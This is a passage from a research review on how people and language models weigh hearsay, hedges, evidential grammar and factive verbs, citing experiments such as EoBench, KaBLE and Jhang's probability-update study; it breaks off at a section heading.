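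In *Dissociation of Processes in Belief* (1992), Ian Begg, Ann Anas and Suzanne Farinacci separated familiarity from memory for the source. They attached statements to sources and told people which sources were truthful and which were not. Suppose a person remembers the source with probability R and otherwise calls the statement true, because it feels familiar, with probability F. Then

P("true" | truthful source) = R + (1 − R) × F

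P("true" | lying source) = (1 − R) × F.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives R. Suppose, for illustration, that F is 0.6 and people call half of all new statements true. If R is 0.4, they call 76 percent of the truthful source's statements true and 36 percent of the liar's. If R drops to 0.1, the figures are 64 and 54 percent, so people believe the liar's statements more often than new ones. Begg and colleagues found that people did this unless the sources were especially memorable. When they made it harder for people to use their memory of the source, R fell but F did not change. Mitchell, Dodson and Schacter (2005), in *fMRI Evidence for the Role of Recollection in Suppressing Misattribution Errors*, describe two ways to do this: giving people a second task while they study the statements, and making the sources harder to tell apart.

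Telling readers that a source is unreliable does not remove the effect of repetition. In *Reading is believing*, undergraduates read statements from one reliable and one unreliable source. Repetition made both sources' statements seem more valid, whether the students learned about the unreliable source before or after reading. It also improved their memory of who had said what, so belief in a statement and memory of its source can increase together. Four experiments in *Repeating Statements Increases Source Credibility* (2025) suggest that repetition may also make the source seem more credible. General warnings seem to work somewhat better. In *Warning and contextual mechanisms in the illusory truth effect*, Navarrete, Lorenzoni and Vespignani (2026) found that a warning at the first reading reduced the credibility that statements gained from repetition. Surrounding the statements with obvious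 falsehoods lowered the credibility of both new and repeated statements.

### How far knowledge protects

In *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth* (2015), Lisa Fazio and colleagues found that repetition raised people's truth ratings even of falsehoods that contradicted what they knew, such as the statement that a sari is the pleated skirt worn by Scots. Psychologists had long assumed that repetition could sway people only about things they did not know. Fazio and colleagues proposed that people consult their knowledge only when a statement does not feel easy to process.

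*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) defends the reverse order, in which fluency matters only when people fail to retrieve the relevant knowledge. Let K be the probability that they retrieve it, F the probability that fluency makes them answer "true" when it has the chance, and G the probability that they guess "true" when they have nothing else to go on. The simplest versions of the two accounts give these probabilities of calling a false statement true:

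- Fluency first: F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G
- Knowledge first: (1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]

If K is 0.9, G is 0.5 and repetition raises F from 0 to 0.3, both accounts predict that people call 5 percent of new falsehoods true. For repeated falsehoods, the fluency-first account predicts about 34 percent and the knowledge-first account 6.5 percent. The two accounts fitted earlier data about equally well, once the knowledge-first model allowed for false statements being harder to recognize than true ones. Two new experiments with 324 people, designed to distinguish the accounts, favored the knowledge-first account. Knowledge therefore probably protects people well against blatant falsehoods, but less against those they could recognize only with some effort.

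### Questions and denials

A claim can influence people even if nobody asserts it. In *Incrimination Through Innuendo* (1981), Daniel Wegner and colleagues showed people headlines about political candidates. A headline might link a candidate with the Mafia, ask whether he had such links, deny that he had them, or report only that he had arrived in town. People thought almost as badly of a candidate after the question as after the assertion. The denial did less damage but still left a worse impression than the neutral headline. When Wegner and colleagues varied the newspaper, its credibility changed the effect of assertions more than the effect of questions.

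Some of this may be sensible. Newspapers rarely ask whether a candidate has Mafia links without some prompting, so the question is weak evidence that he does. Even a denial suggests that someone has accused him. But a disreputable newspaper might ask the question about anyone, so readers should have discounted its questions as well as its assertions.

### Whether evidential grammar helps

Turkish speakers have to choose between first-hand *-DI* and second-hand *-mIş* when they describe past events. In *Does Obligatory Linguistic Marking of Source of Evidence Affect Source Memory?* (2013), Sümeyra Tosun, Jyotsna Vaid and Lisa Geraci tested whether this helps them remember sources. Turkish speakers were worse at remembering both a sentence and the kind of evidence behind it when the sentence was in the second-hand form. English speakers showed no such difference. The grammar may have led Turkish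 readers to discount second-hand information by paying less attention to it, rather than to remember sources better.

In *Monitoring Sources of Event Memories* (2016), Ercenur Ünal, Anna Papafragou and colleagues showed English and Turkish speakers pictures of some events and only the visible results of others. Both groups later reported having seen events that they had only inferred, at equivalent rates. In 2007, Papafragou and other colleagues had found that Korean children, whose language has evidential endings like Turkish, were about as good as English-speaking children of the same age at saying how they had learned something.

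One result does favor an effect of grammar. *Social-Cognitive Processes in Preschoolers' Selective Trust* (Amanda Lucas and colleagues, 2013) compared 144 Turkish, Chinese and English preschoolers and found that the Turkish children were the best at choosing the more accurate of two informants. But the groups differed in much besides language, and preferring an accurate informant is not the same as discounting hearsay.

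### Which of these errors a language model could share

The sleeper effect depends on a delay between reading and answering. A model that answers from its prompt has no comparable delay, because the words *according to Pravda* are still in the text when it computes the answer. It is more like the participants whom Kelman and Hovland had just reminded of the source. If it gives *Pravda* too much weight, forgetting is not the explanation. A model could lose a source in other ways that don't depend on the passage of time. Training might store a claim in the weights without its origin, and software that summarizes a long conversation might keep the claim but drop the attribution.

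Illusory truth and innuendo are more likely to have counterparts within a single prompt, because people show both without a long delay. A model might favor *London* because the word has appeared in the prompt, whether in an assertion, a question or a denial, and researchers have tested separately whether repetition adds to this. This resemblance would not show that the cause is the same, since fluency is an explanation of human judgment. Begg and colleagues' design can still help separate the influence of the source from that of the words. An experimenter can test a model on the same claim after a truthful source reports it, after a lying source reports it, and with no report. If the model is more likely to accept the claim after the truthful source than after the liar, it is using the source. If it is more likely to accept the claim after the liar than with no report, the words themselves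 have an effect that the source does not justify.

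## Comprehension tests: do models know what the markers mean?

A model can weigh a marker sensibly only if it has learned, in some form, what the marker means. Researchers have tested this by asking models what a marked sentence implies, how sure its speaker is, or which marker belongs in a gap. These tests don't measure whether the model itself accepts the claim.

### Entailment with *said* and *knows*

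In an entailment task, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and picks one of three labels. The correct label is *entailment* if the hypothesis must be true when the premise is, *contradiction* if it must be false, and *neutral* if it could be either. *The guard knows that the museum is closed* entails *The museum is closed*. If the premise is *The guard said that the museum is closed*, the correct label is neutral, because the guard may be lying or mistaken. Linguists call verbs like *know* veridical because the clause after them must be true if the whole sentence is.

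The neutral label covers every degree of support short of a guarantee. It is correct for a guard's statement, a rumor and a guess, although a careful reader would give them very different weight.

Ross and Pavlick tested this in 2019 on people and on BERT, an early Google language model, using 1,500 sentence pairs and 137 verbs. According to Jhang's summary in *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), both tended to treat the verbs as veridical, meaning that they took the clause after the verb to be true. *Exploring Transitivity in Neural NLI Models through Veridicality* (2021) also notes that people mostly judged the clause true even after a verb such as *believe*. People usually have some reason for what they say and believe, so a reader with no other evidence may sensibly conclude that the clause is probably true.

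The CommitmentBank, also from 2019, collects people's ratings of how committed a speaker is to the truth of a clause under a negation, a modal, a question or a conditional. *He Thinks He Knows Better than the Doctors* (2021) examined BERT's errors on this and two similar data sets. BERT tended to fail on sentences that looked like others but had a different answer. For instance, it could not infer that a person who "was misled to do" something did it, because that verb had not appeared in that construction during training. BERT had apparently learned surface patterns rather than how a verb's meaning combines with the rest of the sentence.

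Larger models had similar trouble. Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2023), in *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, started with easy pairs, such as the premise that a princess has given birth and the hypothesis that someone has. They then put the premise after either a phrase that presupposes it (*we are happy that*) or a non-factive phrase, which leaves its truth open (*I hope*). The table shows the percentage of the time that people and models chose *entailment*. The people's answers are also the correct ones.

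| | Premise alone | After *we are happy that* and similar | After *I hope* and similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 39.0 | 65.4 | 51.0 |
| ChatGPT | 53.0 | 72.3 | 56.7 |
| GPT-4 | 100 | 100 | 97.0 |
| LLaMA 2 (70B) | 31.0 | 32.0 | 29.7 |

GPT-4 solved all the easy pairs but almost completely missed the effect of the non-factive phrases. It did a little better on another set, where *she planted blue and purple pansies* entails *she planted pansies*. Adding non-factive phrases to that set lowered the share of pairs it labeled as entailment from 70 to 44 percent, but the correct share was zero.

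Basmov and colleagues also tested nine adverbs, including *allegedly*, *reportedly* and *supposedly*. *These persons were allegedly inhabiting the home* does not entail *These persons were inhabiting the home*, and people labeled all such pairs neutral. GPT-4 labeled 38 percent of them neutral, and the other three models less than 10 percent. An earlier version of GPT-4 had labeled 70 percent neutral.

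The annotators in this study were much stricter than Ross and Pavlick's. They were experienced and had worked for Basmov and colleagues before, and they may have taken the question to ask what logically follows. A model could have taken it to ask what is probably true. That might excuse some errors with *I think* or *reportedly*, but hardly those with *I hope*, since someone who hopes that a child has been born doesn't yet know. The models date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would do.

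A non-factive verb can also suggest that a belief is false. In stories about a character looking for a book that someone has moved, a model has to complete either *John thinks the book is in the...* or *John looks for the book in the...*. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) reports that both people and the 41 open-weight models it covers were more likely to name the book's old location after *thinks* than after *looks for*. One explanation is that a speaker who thought John was right would have chosen *knows*.

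### Whether models reason about the speaker

In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked twelve newer models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon, Gemma 4 and Claude families whether a speaker called Robin made sense when she said things like *The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that*. Both halves could be true, but nobody can sensibly assert them together, because asserting the first half commits the speaker to believing it. The philosopher G. E. Moore described this paradox in 1942.

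Nearly all the models ranked the sentences as people do, with Moore sentences below ordinary sentences and above plain contradictions. They also accepted Robin's words far more often when she read *The side gate is closed* aloud from a worksheet and then added that she didn't believe it. The increase was 53 percentage points with step-by-step reasoning and 40 without. The worksheet made much less difference to ordinary sentences (6 points with reasoning and 15 without) and to Moore sentences that Robin was not reading out (−4 and 10 points).

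Zheng and colleagues then tested whether the models reached these judgments by thinking about the speaker. They asked each model what Robin could say in various situations, and separately which situation she might be in if she said a given sentence. A listener who reasons about the speaker should combine the two by Bayes' rule:

P(situation | sentence) ∝ P(situation) × P(sentence | situation).

A listener who hears Robin say a sentence should rule out any situation in which she would never say it, but the models did not do this. In one situation, Robin has evidence that the gate is closed but believes that it isn't. When the models chose her words, the only statement they accepted was that the gate is not closed. But when they interpreted Moore's sentence, they treated that situation as possible. Step-by-step reasoning made such mismatches more common.

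The models' written reasoning suggests that they generally judged the sentences by applying a remembered rule about Moore's paradox. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 mentioned Moore by name in more than 89 percent of cases. Such a rule may work well enough for a famous example, but most of the ways people report or hedge a claim have no well-known rule.

### Belief, knowledge and fact

Suppose a user writes *I believe that X. Do I believe that X?* The answer is yes, whether or not X is true. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) included this question in KaBLE, a set of 13 tasks on belief, knowledge and fact. The 15 models tested averaged 54.4 percent on first-person belief tasks and 80.7 percent on tasks about what somebody else believes. The models also had a weak grasp of the fact that people can only know things that are true.

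*Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) reports results for 24 models. GPT-4o acknowledged that users held the beliefs they stated 98.2 percent of the time when the beliefs were true, but only 64.4 percent when they were false. DeepSeek R1's rate fell from over 90 percent for true beliefs to 14.4 percent for false ones. The newer models recognized 95 percent of false beliefs attributed to someone else, but 62.6 percent of those attributed to the user. According to Nature Asia's press release on the article (2025), models often corrected the user instead of acknowledging the belief.

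This suggests that the models were judging whether the user was right instead of answering the question they were asked. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, tested this idea on ten open-weight models, including four from the Qwen 3.5 family, with 18 ways of stating a belief, such as *I was told* and *I read online*. With *I believe*, the models confirmed true beliefs 28 percentage points more often than false ones. The gap rose to 50 points with *I vaguely remember* and 49 with *I am certain*. With *I seriously doubt*, the models confirmed true beliefs 14 points less often than false ones. This reversal fits the explanation, since a user who doubts a false claim is right to do so.

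The five largest models did well when the user claimed to be 0 to 80 percent confident. When the user claimed to be 100 percent confident, the models' accuracy on false claims dropped by 18 to 48 points.

In 43 percent of a sample of their written reasoning, the models checked whether the claim was true. When the claim was false, they answered correctly 25 percent of the time if they had checked it and 76 percent of the time if they had not. To find out whether the checking caused the errors, Nguyen and Salim told the models either to check the facts or not to. The table shows the percentage of false beliefs that the models confirmed.

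| Wording | No instruction | Told to check facts | Told not to |
|---|---|---|---|
| *I believe*, *think*, *suppose*, *am certain* | 48.3 | 37.2 | 80.7 |
| *I am 80% confident* | 57.0 | 36.0 | 81.5 |
| *I vaguely remember* | 33.4 | 25.0 | 62.0 |
| *I seriously doubt* | 69.1 | 61.2 | 80.6 |

The models could therefore usually tell what the user believed, but tended to judge the claim instead. The KaBLE scores are better evidence of this habit than of whether models understand *believe*. Even with the instruction, the models missed about a fifth of the false beliefs stated with *believe* and similar verbs. Nguyen and Salim did not test the leading commercial models, which may behave differently.

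### Turning *probably* into a number

In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) asked 94 people and ten models how probable a speaker considers something when she describes it with one of 14 expressions, such as *likely* or *possible*. In a typical item, Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets, and the reader estimates the probability from Maria's point of view. Readers can't know whether such statements are true, so their own opinions should not interfere.

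Belem and colleagues scored each answer by the share of people who had given the same number. Always giving the most popular number would score 27.6 percent. Individual people averaged 17.6 percent, while Gemini scored 25.4 and GPT-4 24.4, and seven of the ten models did significantly better than the average person. Typical answers score higher under this method, and the models' answers varied less than people's, so the higher scores do not mean that the models understood the words better.

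The models did worse on statements whose truth they could judge, such as facts about geography. The six best models rated the speaker's confidence 7 points lower, on average, when the statement was false than when it was true, even though she used the same words. People showed a much smaller difference. On another 400 statements from school science, the gap was about 6 to 17 points for nine of the ten models. As in KaBLE, the models' own assessment of a claim affected their answers about what someone else thought.

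This can change how a model passes on a report. Belem and colleagues asked ChatGPT for headlines about two imaginary studies in which researchers called their findings "probable". ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" that humans are the main cause of climate change, but that the other study "suggests" a "possible link" between early vaccination and autism. A careful editor might also treat the second study more cautiously, but a reader could not tell from the headlines that both teams had expressed the same confidence.

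Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to put numbers on eleven expressions with no speaker or statement attached. They compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did. Their numbers agreed with people's for *impossible*, *even chance* and *certain*, but were somewhat higher for most other expressions. People's averages for *likely* and *unlikely* add up to 85, while the models' add up to about 96. The biggest difference was for *possible*, which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. The human average is misleading because some people take *possible* to mean a chance near zero and others near 50 percent.

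Petridis and colleagues also checked whether each model was consistent with itself. They gave it a number, asked for a word that described it, and later asked what number the word meant. GPT-5.5's answer was within 4.5 points of the original number on average. A model that ignored the word and always answered 50 would miss by 25 points, and four smaller models, including GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3 8B, did worse.

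A model can interpret these words as people do and still use them differently. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 to express their confidence in words, then converted the words to numbers using human ratings. In seven of eight tests, these scores helped to separate right answers from wrong ones. On a set of school mathematics problems, however, GPT-4o's scores did this worse than chance.

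### The Turkish experiment

Karakaş and Şimşek tested comprehension through grammar, by asking Turkish speakers and models to supply the missing verb at the end of a sentence. Every sentence credited its information to someone else, and only the reliability of that source varied. In one pair, news about the water supply came from either the municipality's text-message alert or the woman next door. Both are reports, so a rule based purely on the type of evidence would predict *-mIş* throughout. Karakaş and Şimşek first had other people rate the sources, and replaced or revised items whose two sources did not differ clearly in credibility.

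The 75 speakers each completed 20 sentences with trusted sources, 20 with distrusted ones and 20 unrelated ones:

| | *-DI* | *-mIş* | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted source | 727 (48.5%) | 347 (23.1%) | 426 (28.4%) |
| Distrusted source | 548 (36.5%) | 509 (33.9%) | 443 (29.5%) |

When Karakaş and Şimşek compared sentences with matching content, the odds of people using *-DI* rather than *-mIş* were about twice as high when the source was trusted. People used *-DI* slightly more often than *-mIş* even for distrusted sources, which counts against the view that *-DI* always marks first-hand evidence. The experiment does not show whether *-DI* itself expresses commitment or whether people treated reliable news as established fact.

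Karakaş and Şimşek then gave ten models 200 such sentences, half with trusted sources and half with distrusted ones. The test had three versions. The first left the gap open, the second asked for a past-tense verb, and the third offered a choice between the two forms. Many answers contained neither suffix. In the first version, the share of usable answers ranged from 64.5 percent for Gemma-3-27B to zero for one Turkish model. The next table gives the percentage of *-DI* among answers with either suffix, first for trusted and then for distrusted sources.

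| | Open gap | Past tense required | Choice of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish speakers | 67.7 → 51.8 | not tested | not tested |
| Gemma-3-27B | 98.5 → 88.9 | 97.9 → 84.5 | 78.9 → 66.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, Turkish version | 98.8 → 91.9 | 100 → 97.8 | 60.0 → 44.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.7 → 89.0 | 88.9 → 92.1 | 81.0 → 77.0 |
| Orbita | 67.5 → 81.5 | 76.0 → 57.9 | 91.0 → 84.0 |

Only Gemma-3-27B shifted clearly in the human direction in both of the first two versions. In the second, it used *-mIş* for 2 of 95 trusted sources and 15 of 97 distrusted ones. Orbita shifted in the opposite direction from humans in the first version and in the same direction in the other two. The remaining models mostly showed small or unreliable differences, and several chose the same suffix almost every time. Some of the significant results in the first version are less certain than they look, because Karakaş and Şimşek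 counted three runs of each sentence as separate answers.

In the third version, eight models used *-DI* more often for trusted sources, but no model's difference remained significant after correction for the number of models tested. This is limited evidence of a gap between models and people. Gemma-2-9B's 16-point shift was as large as the human one, but it was based on 100 sentences of each kind, compared with 1,500 human completions.

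Karakaş and Şimşek also scored the models on whether they chose *-DI* for trusted sources and *-mIş* for distrusted ones. Most scored between 50 and 58 percent, close to chance. By the same measure, the human completions that used one of the two suffixes would have scored only 58 percent. The *-DI* form was always option A, so a preference for the first option could have looked like a preference for *-DI*.

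The experiment shows that most of these models were erratic from one prompt to the next. But among the models whose size Karakaş and Şimşek report, the largest had 32 billion parameters (weights), most had fewer than 10 billion, and one had only 10 million. We can therefore infer little from their results about whether the leading models of 2026 connect a source's reliability to the choice of suffix.

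### Understanding a marker without using it

A model could correctly label *London is allegedly the capital of France* as neutral and still answer *London* when asked for the capital of France. Researchers can detect this only by asking about the claim itself. In EoBench, Du and colleagues count a model as accepting the false claim only if it answers both that London is the capital and that Paris is not. A model may also identify a source as reliable without relying on it.

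Entailment labels also don't capture how much a report should change a belief. Jhang gives the example of someone who sees wet ground and umbrellas, concludes that it has rained, and then learns of a water-splashing festival nearby. *Someone said that there is a festival* does not entail that there is one, but it should still make rain somewhat less probable. A model's correct answer of *neutral* doesn't show how much the model would lower that probability, if at all.

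## Prompt experiments that reword the same claim

To test whether these markers affect models' answers, researchers word the same question or claim in several ways and compare the results. If the rest of the prompt stays the same, a consistent difference must come from the wording.

### Fifty ways to introduce an answer

In an early experiment, Zhou and colleagues added a phrase to the end of trivia questions and let the model finish the sentence. *What is the capital of France?* became *What is the capital of France? I think it's...* They collected fifty phrases and sorted them into weakeners, which hedge the answer (*I think it's*), and strengtheners, which contain a booster (*I'm certain it's*) or a factive verb (*We realize it's*). Evidential markers such as *Wikipedia says it's* can belong to either group.

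The questions included 53 about capital cities and 200 from each of three larger collections. The original GPT-3 averaged 40 percent accuracy after strengtheners and 47 percent after weakeners, and the gap was 17 points on the capitals. Zhou and colleagues had expected the model either to ignore the phrases or to do better after confident ones. Factive verbs caused most of the drop in accuracy. GPT-3 named the right capital only 14 percent of the time after *We realize it's*, although many other phrases led to perfect scores.

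However, hedged prompts did not generally score higher than a plain question. On the TriviaQA collection, GPT-3 scored 63 percent with no added phrase, 56 percent after *I would need to double check but maybe it's* and 42 percent after *I'm certain it's*. *Online says it's* was one of the few phrases that helped, at 66 percent. GPT-4 showed the same pattern with smaller gaps. It scored 82.2 percent after hedges, compared with 79.3 after boosters, and 77.1 percent after factive verbs, compared with 82.1 after other verbs. Evidential markers raised its score by about 2 points.

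Zhou and colleagues looked for an explanation in the Pile, a public collection of training text. In its pages from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, *I'm sure* and *It must be* appeared 280 times per million words in questions and 104 times in answers. *It could be* and *Maybe it's* appeared 222 times in questions and 436 times in answers. People asking for help write things like *I'm sure it's a simple error*, and people giving it write *I think this should work for you*. A model trained on such text may therefore associate confident phrases with people who don't know the answer.

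Numbers had a similar effect. In 21 of 28 comparisons, the model gave the right answer a lower probability after a phrase with *100%* than after the same phrase with *90%*. Zhou and colleagues read 100 forum passages containing *100%*. Of these, 44 had a negation, as in *I'm not 100% sure*, and only 3 expressed complete certainty.

This explanation is plausible, but nobody tested it by changing the training text. Another weakness is that the word counts are for phrases like *I'm sure*, while factive verbs like *realize* did the most harm. Zhou and colleagues ruled out one simpler explanation, that the harmful phrases were merely rare or awkward. They found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how predictable a phrase was and accuracy.

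In these prompts, the phrase came before a blank, and the model filled in the answer. The results show that a phrase can change what a model writes next, but not whether a model would more readily treat a claim as true after *I'm certain* than after *I think*, because the prompts contained no claim.

### One false claim in nineteen wordings

Every sentence in EoBench, the test set by Du and colleagues, contains a false claim. They took 3,462 facts from an existing collection of questions about topics such as capitals and authors. For each fact, they picked a wrong answer of the same kind and put the resulting falsehood into 19 types of wording, with ten sentence patterns for each type. This gave 65,778 sentences.

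After each sentence, the model answers two yes-or-no questions, one about the false answer and one about the true one. It follows the context if it accepts only the false answer, and its memory if it accepts only the true one. Asking both questions guards against models that tend to say "no" to everything. If C is the number of items on which the model follows the context and M the number on which it follows its memory, then

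context-following rate = C / (C + M).

The rate excludes inconsistent answers. If a model accepted 20 of 100 false claims, rejected 60 and contradicted itself on the other 20, its rate would be 20/80, or 25 percent.

Du and colleagues scored each model only on facts that it got right on both questions without the added sentence. They tested 18 models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with 1 to 30 billion parameters, and dropped two that got fewer than a tenth of the facts right. For each of the remaining 16, they ranked the 19 wordings by context-following rate. They then tested whether each wording's average rank differed from what chance would produce.

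| Average rank | Wordings |
|---|---|
| More persuasive than chance predicts | child-directed tone, imperative (*Remember that...*), formal tone, appeal to authority, supposition (*Suppose...*), emotional appeal |
| No significant difference | plain assertion, hearsay (*I've heard that...*), strong stance (*definitely*), presupposition, material conditional (*If Berlin is the capital of Germany, then...*), informal, poetic, social-media and sarcastic tones |
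| Less persuasive than chance predicts | counterfactual, belief report (*My brother believes...*), weak stance (*might*), question (*Isn't London...?*) |

Neither hearsay nor plain assertion was more or less persuasive than average. EoBench therefore gives no clear sign that these models treat *I've heard that* as a reason for caution. It also doesn't prove that they ignore the phrase, because some models may have discounted hearsay while others gave it more weight, and Du and colleagues did not test hearsay directly against plain assertion.

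Part of the ranking matches how a careful reader would judge the phrases, since appeals to authority counted for more than belief reports. But those two types differ in their sources as well as their grammar. The authorities include the United Nations and National Geographic, while the believers include *my dentist* and *my neighbor*, so the comparison can't show how models would respond to *according to my dentist*.

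Other results are harder to defend. *Okay sweetie, so the capital of France is London* and *Remember that London is the capital of France* contain no more evidence than the plain sentence, yet both types of wording ranked above average. The high rank of suppositions may be less of a problem. If a user writes *Suppose London is the capital of France* and then asks whether it is, a model that says yes may be going along with the exercise. A counterfactual doesn't say that London is the capital, so its low rank is not evidence of skepticism.

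Ranks also don't show how large the differences are. A wording could rank high whether it adds one percentage point or thirty in every model.

### Larger models and instruction tuning

In the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, larger models generally accepted fewer of the false claims. The smallest instruction-tuned Gemma accepted almost all of them. Du and colleagues suggest that larger models store more facts and store them more firmly. The instruction-tuned Qwen3 models were an exception. Their acceptance rates stayed high at every size for most wordings, and varied much with size only for those that mention a source (authority, belief report and hearsay).

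Base models were usually at least as easy to persuade as their instruction-tuned versions. In three of the models, the difference was largest for wordings that express certainty or doubt. Qwen3-8B was again an exception, with its instruction-tuned version accepting false claims 18.1 percentage points more often than its base version. Instruction tuning therefore doesn't reliably make a model harder to persuade, and its effect probably depends on the examples the developers used.

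The gaps between groups of wordings also tended to grow with model size, though less clearly in the Llama family. This makes sense, since a model that accepts nearly everything can't respond much to wording. But Du and colleagues removed the facts each model didn't know, so each model faced a different set of questions. The models that knew the most answered more than 30,000 items correctly, and the smallest base Gemma answered 4,732, so part of any difference between models could come from the facts they were tested on.

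### Whether models discount hedges

The low rank of *might* in EoBench suggests that models discount hedged claims, but every claim in EoBench contradicts something the model learned in training. When a model rejects *London might be the capital of France*, it could be giving the claim less weight because of the hedge, or the hedge could just make it easier for the model to return to the answer it already favored. To separate the two, researchers would also have to hedge true claims and claims for which the model has no favored answer.

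A model could give full weight to *London might be the capital of France* and still answer no to the yes-or-no question *Is London the capital of France?*, because *might* leaves open that London isn't the capital. The context-following rate counts only changed answers, so it doesn't show how much a hedge moved the model's probabilities, if at all.

The sentences also come from templates that each vary one feature. Real users combine features, as in *I'm pretty sure my doctor said it might be gout*, and a few stock words can't represent every kind of hedge. Finally, the models have at most 30 billion parameters and are well behind the leading models of late 2026. If the trends with size continue, which EoBench can't confirm, leading models would accept fewer false claims about familiar facts but respond more to differences in wording.

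Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, used a claim that models couldn't check against their own knowledge. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.1 70B, had a note that wrongly described a fictional employee as an administrator, and decided whether to grant her requests for access. When the note stated this flatly, the models granted every request that an administrator could make. When it used *probably* or *rumor has it*, they granted far fewer, and often none. But most models treated *reportedly* much like a flat statement.

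*Reportedly* and *rumor has it* both present a claim as second-hand. If the models had been discounting information simply because it was second-hand, both phrases should have reduced the number of requests they granted. The difference suggests that the models were responding to the doubt that *rumor* conveys. Kwon tested only one claim of this kind in detail, in a small invented setting, so other wordings could produce different results. Still, the result is a reason not to treat "hedges" or "hearsay" as a single category.

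### "Something else you learned" and "someone said"

Jhang measured changes in probability and used new information that could be true. The items come from a collection of sentences people wrote to make a conclusion more or less likely. Each item has a short description of a scene and a statement about it that may be true. It also has two possible additions, a strengthener that supports the statement and a weakener that counts against it.

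The model first estimates the probability of the statement from the description alone. In separate conversations, it makes the estimate again with one of the additions, which follows either *Here is something else you learned* or *Someone said that*. Suppose the probability is p₀ at the start, p₊ after the strengthener and p₋ after the weakener. Jhang's measure is the average movement in the expected direction:

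movement = ½ [(p₊ − p₀) + (p₀ − p₋)] = ½ (p₊ − p₋).

The starting probability cancels out when the two changes are averaged. For example, OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol raised its estimate by an average of 25.9 points after strengtheners and lowered it by an average of 24.7 after weakeners, so its movement was 25.3 points.

Jhang ran this test on 15 configurations (combinations of a model and a way of running it), with 120 or 240 scenes each. When the prompt said *you learned*, the model's estimate moved in the expected direction in all 15, by 16.1 to 28.9 points on average. *Someone said* significantly reduced the movement in 13 of them, by 2.0 to 8.9 points. The table gives results for seven configurations. A reversal is an addition that moved the model's estimate the wrong way.

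| | Movement after *you learned* (points) | Loss after *someone said* (points) | Reversals, *you learned* → *someone said* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18.6 | 2.0 | 14.6% → 17.3% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 20.0 | 4.8 | 16.3% → 22.1% |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 25.3 | 5.4 | 9.2% → 11.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17.6 | 0.9 | 16.3% → 19.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22.0 | 3.1 | 7.9% → 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning effort | 26.6 | 4.1 | 6.2% → 9.2% |
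| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning effort | 28.3 | 4.1 | 5.0% → 7.9% |

The two configurations without a significant loss were gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5-4B, whose movement was 0.6 points larger after *someone said*. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had the largest loss, 8.9 points out of 28.9. Most models therefore responded to the wording, but an anonymous report still had most of the effect of an established fact. Gemini 3.8 Flash lost 4.1 points at both levels of reasoning effort.

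Hearsay may not account for all of the loss. *Learn* is a factive verb, so *something else you learned* presents the addition as true. Jhang did not include a version that stated the addition with no introduction, so the loss could come from the doubt in *someone said*, the assurance in *you learned*, or both. *Someone said* is also only one way to report a claim, and a named source might have a different effect.

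Jhang also asked models for five estimates with a weight for each, instead of a single number. For gpt-6.1-sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, gpt-oss-120b and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the estimates were closer together after *you learned* than at the start, and 6 to 11 percent more spread out after *someone said* than after *you learned*. Jhang chose this comparison only after seeing the main results, but it fits the idea that these models are more uncertain about how to treat a report. Qwen3-8B and OLMo-2-7B did not show the pattern.

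### Updates in the wrong direction

In all seven configurations in the table, reversals also became more common after *someone said*. A reader who trusted reports somewhat less than facts would make smaller updates, but in the same direction. Jhang concludes that reporting a sentence can change the direction of an update as well as its size.

Random variation could produce some of this increase. Suppose a model truly moves 10 points on every item, but random variation gives the measured movement a standard deviation of 10 points. The model will appear to move the wrong way about 16 percent of the time. If *someone said* reduces the true movement to 8 points, the figure rises to 21 percent, even though the model never treats a report as evidence against its content.

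This may explain much of the increase for Qwen3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, whose answers to an identical prompt differed by 8 to 10 points on average. It's a less convincing explanation for gpt-6.1-sol, whose answers differed by only 2.3 points. Some items are also debatable. People who checked the sentences for the collection's creators judged about 9 percent of the weakeners to be strengtheners.

Models sometimes dismiss a report altogether. In a scene with college football players in a game, the weakener was that the players were all ten years old. Gemma 4 26B lowered its estimate from 80 percent to 0 when told it had learned this, but raised it to 100 percent when told that someone had said it. In another scene, a child was carrying a backpack, and the weakener was that the child was running away from home. Five models gave estimates of 0 to 5 percent when the prompt said *you learned* and 60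 to 85 percent when it said *someone said*.

Doubting these reports is reasonable. An anonymous remark that college players are ten years old is more likely to be a joke or a mistake than the truth. But a reader who dismisses it should return to roughly her earlier estimate, with little reason to be more confident than before. Jhang offers two possible explanations. In conversation, people often use *someone said that* to hint that they don't believe the claim, and models may have learned to read the phrase that way. Or models may reason about why a person would make the claim instead of about the claim itself.

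The effect also differed between strengtheners and weakeners, whereas a single discount for second-hand information would have reduced both. OLMo-2-7B raised its estimates by 14.4 points after strengtheners it had "learned" but only 4.7 after reported ones, while its response to weakeners hardly changed. In gpt-6.1-sol, weakeners accounted for most of the loss, with their effect falling from 24.7 to 16.5 points.

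### Why Jhang sets no correct size of update

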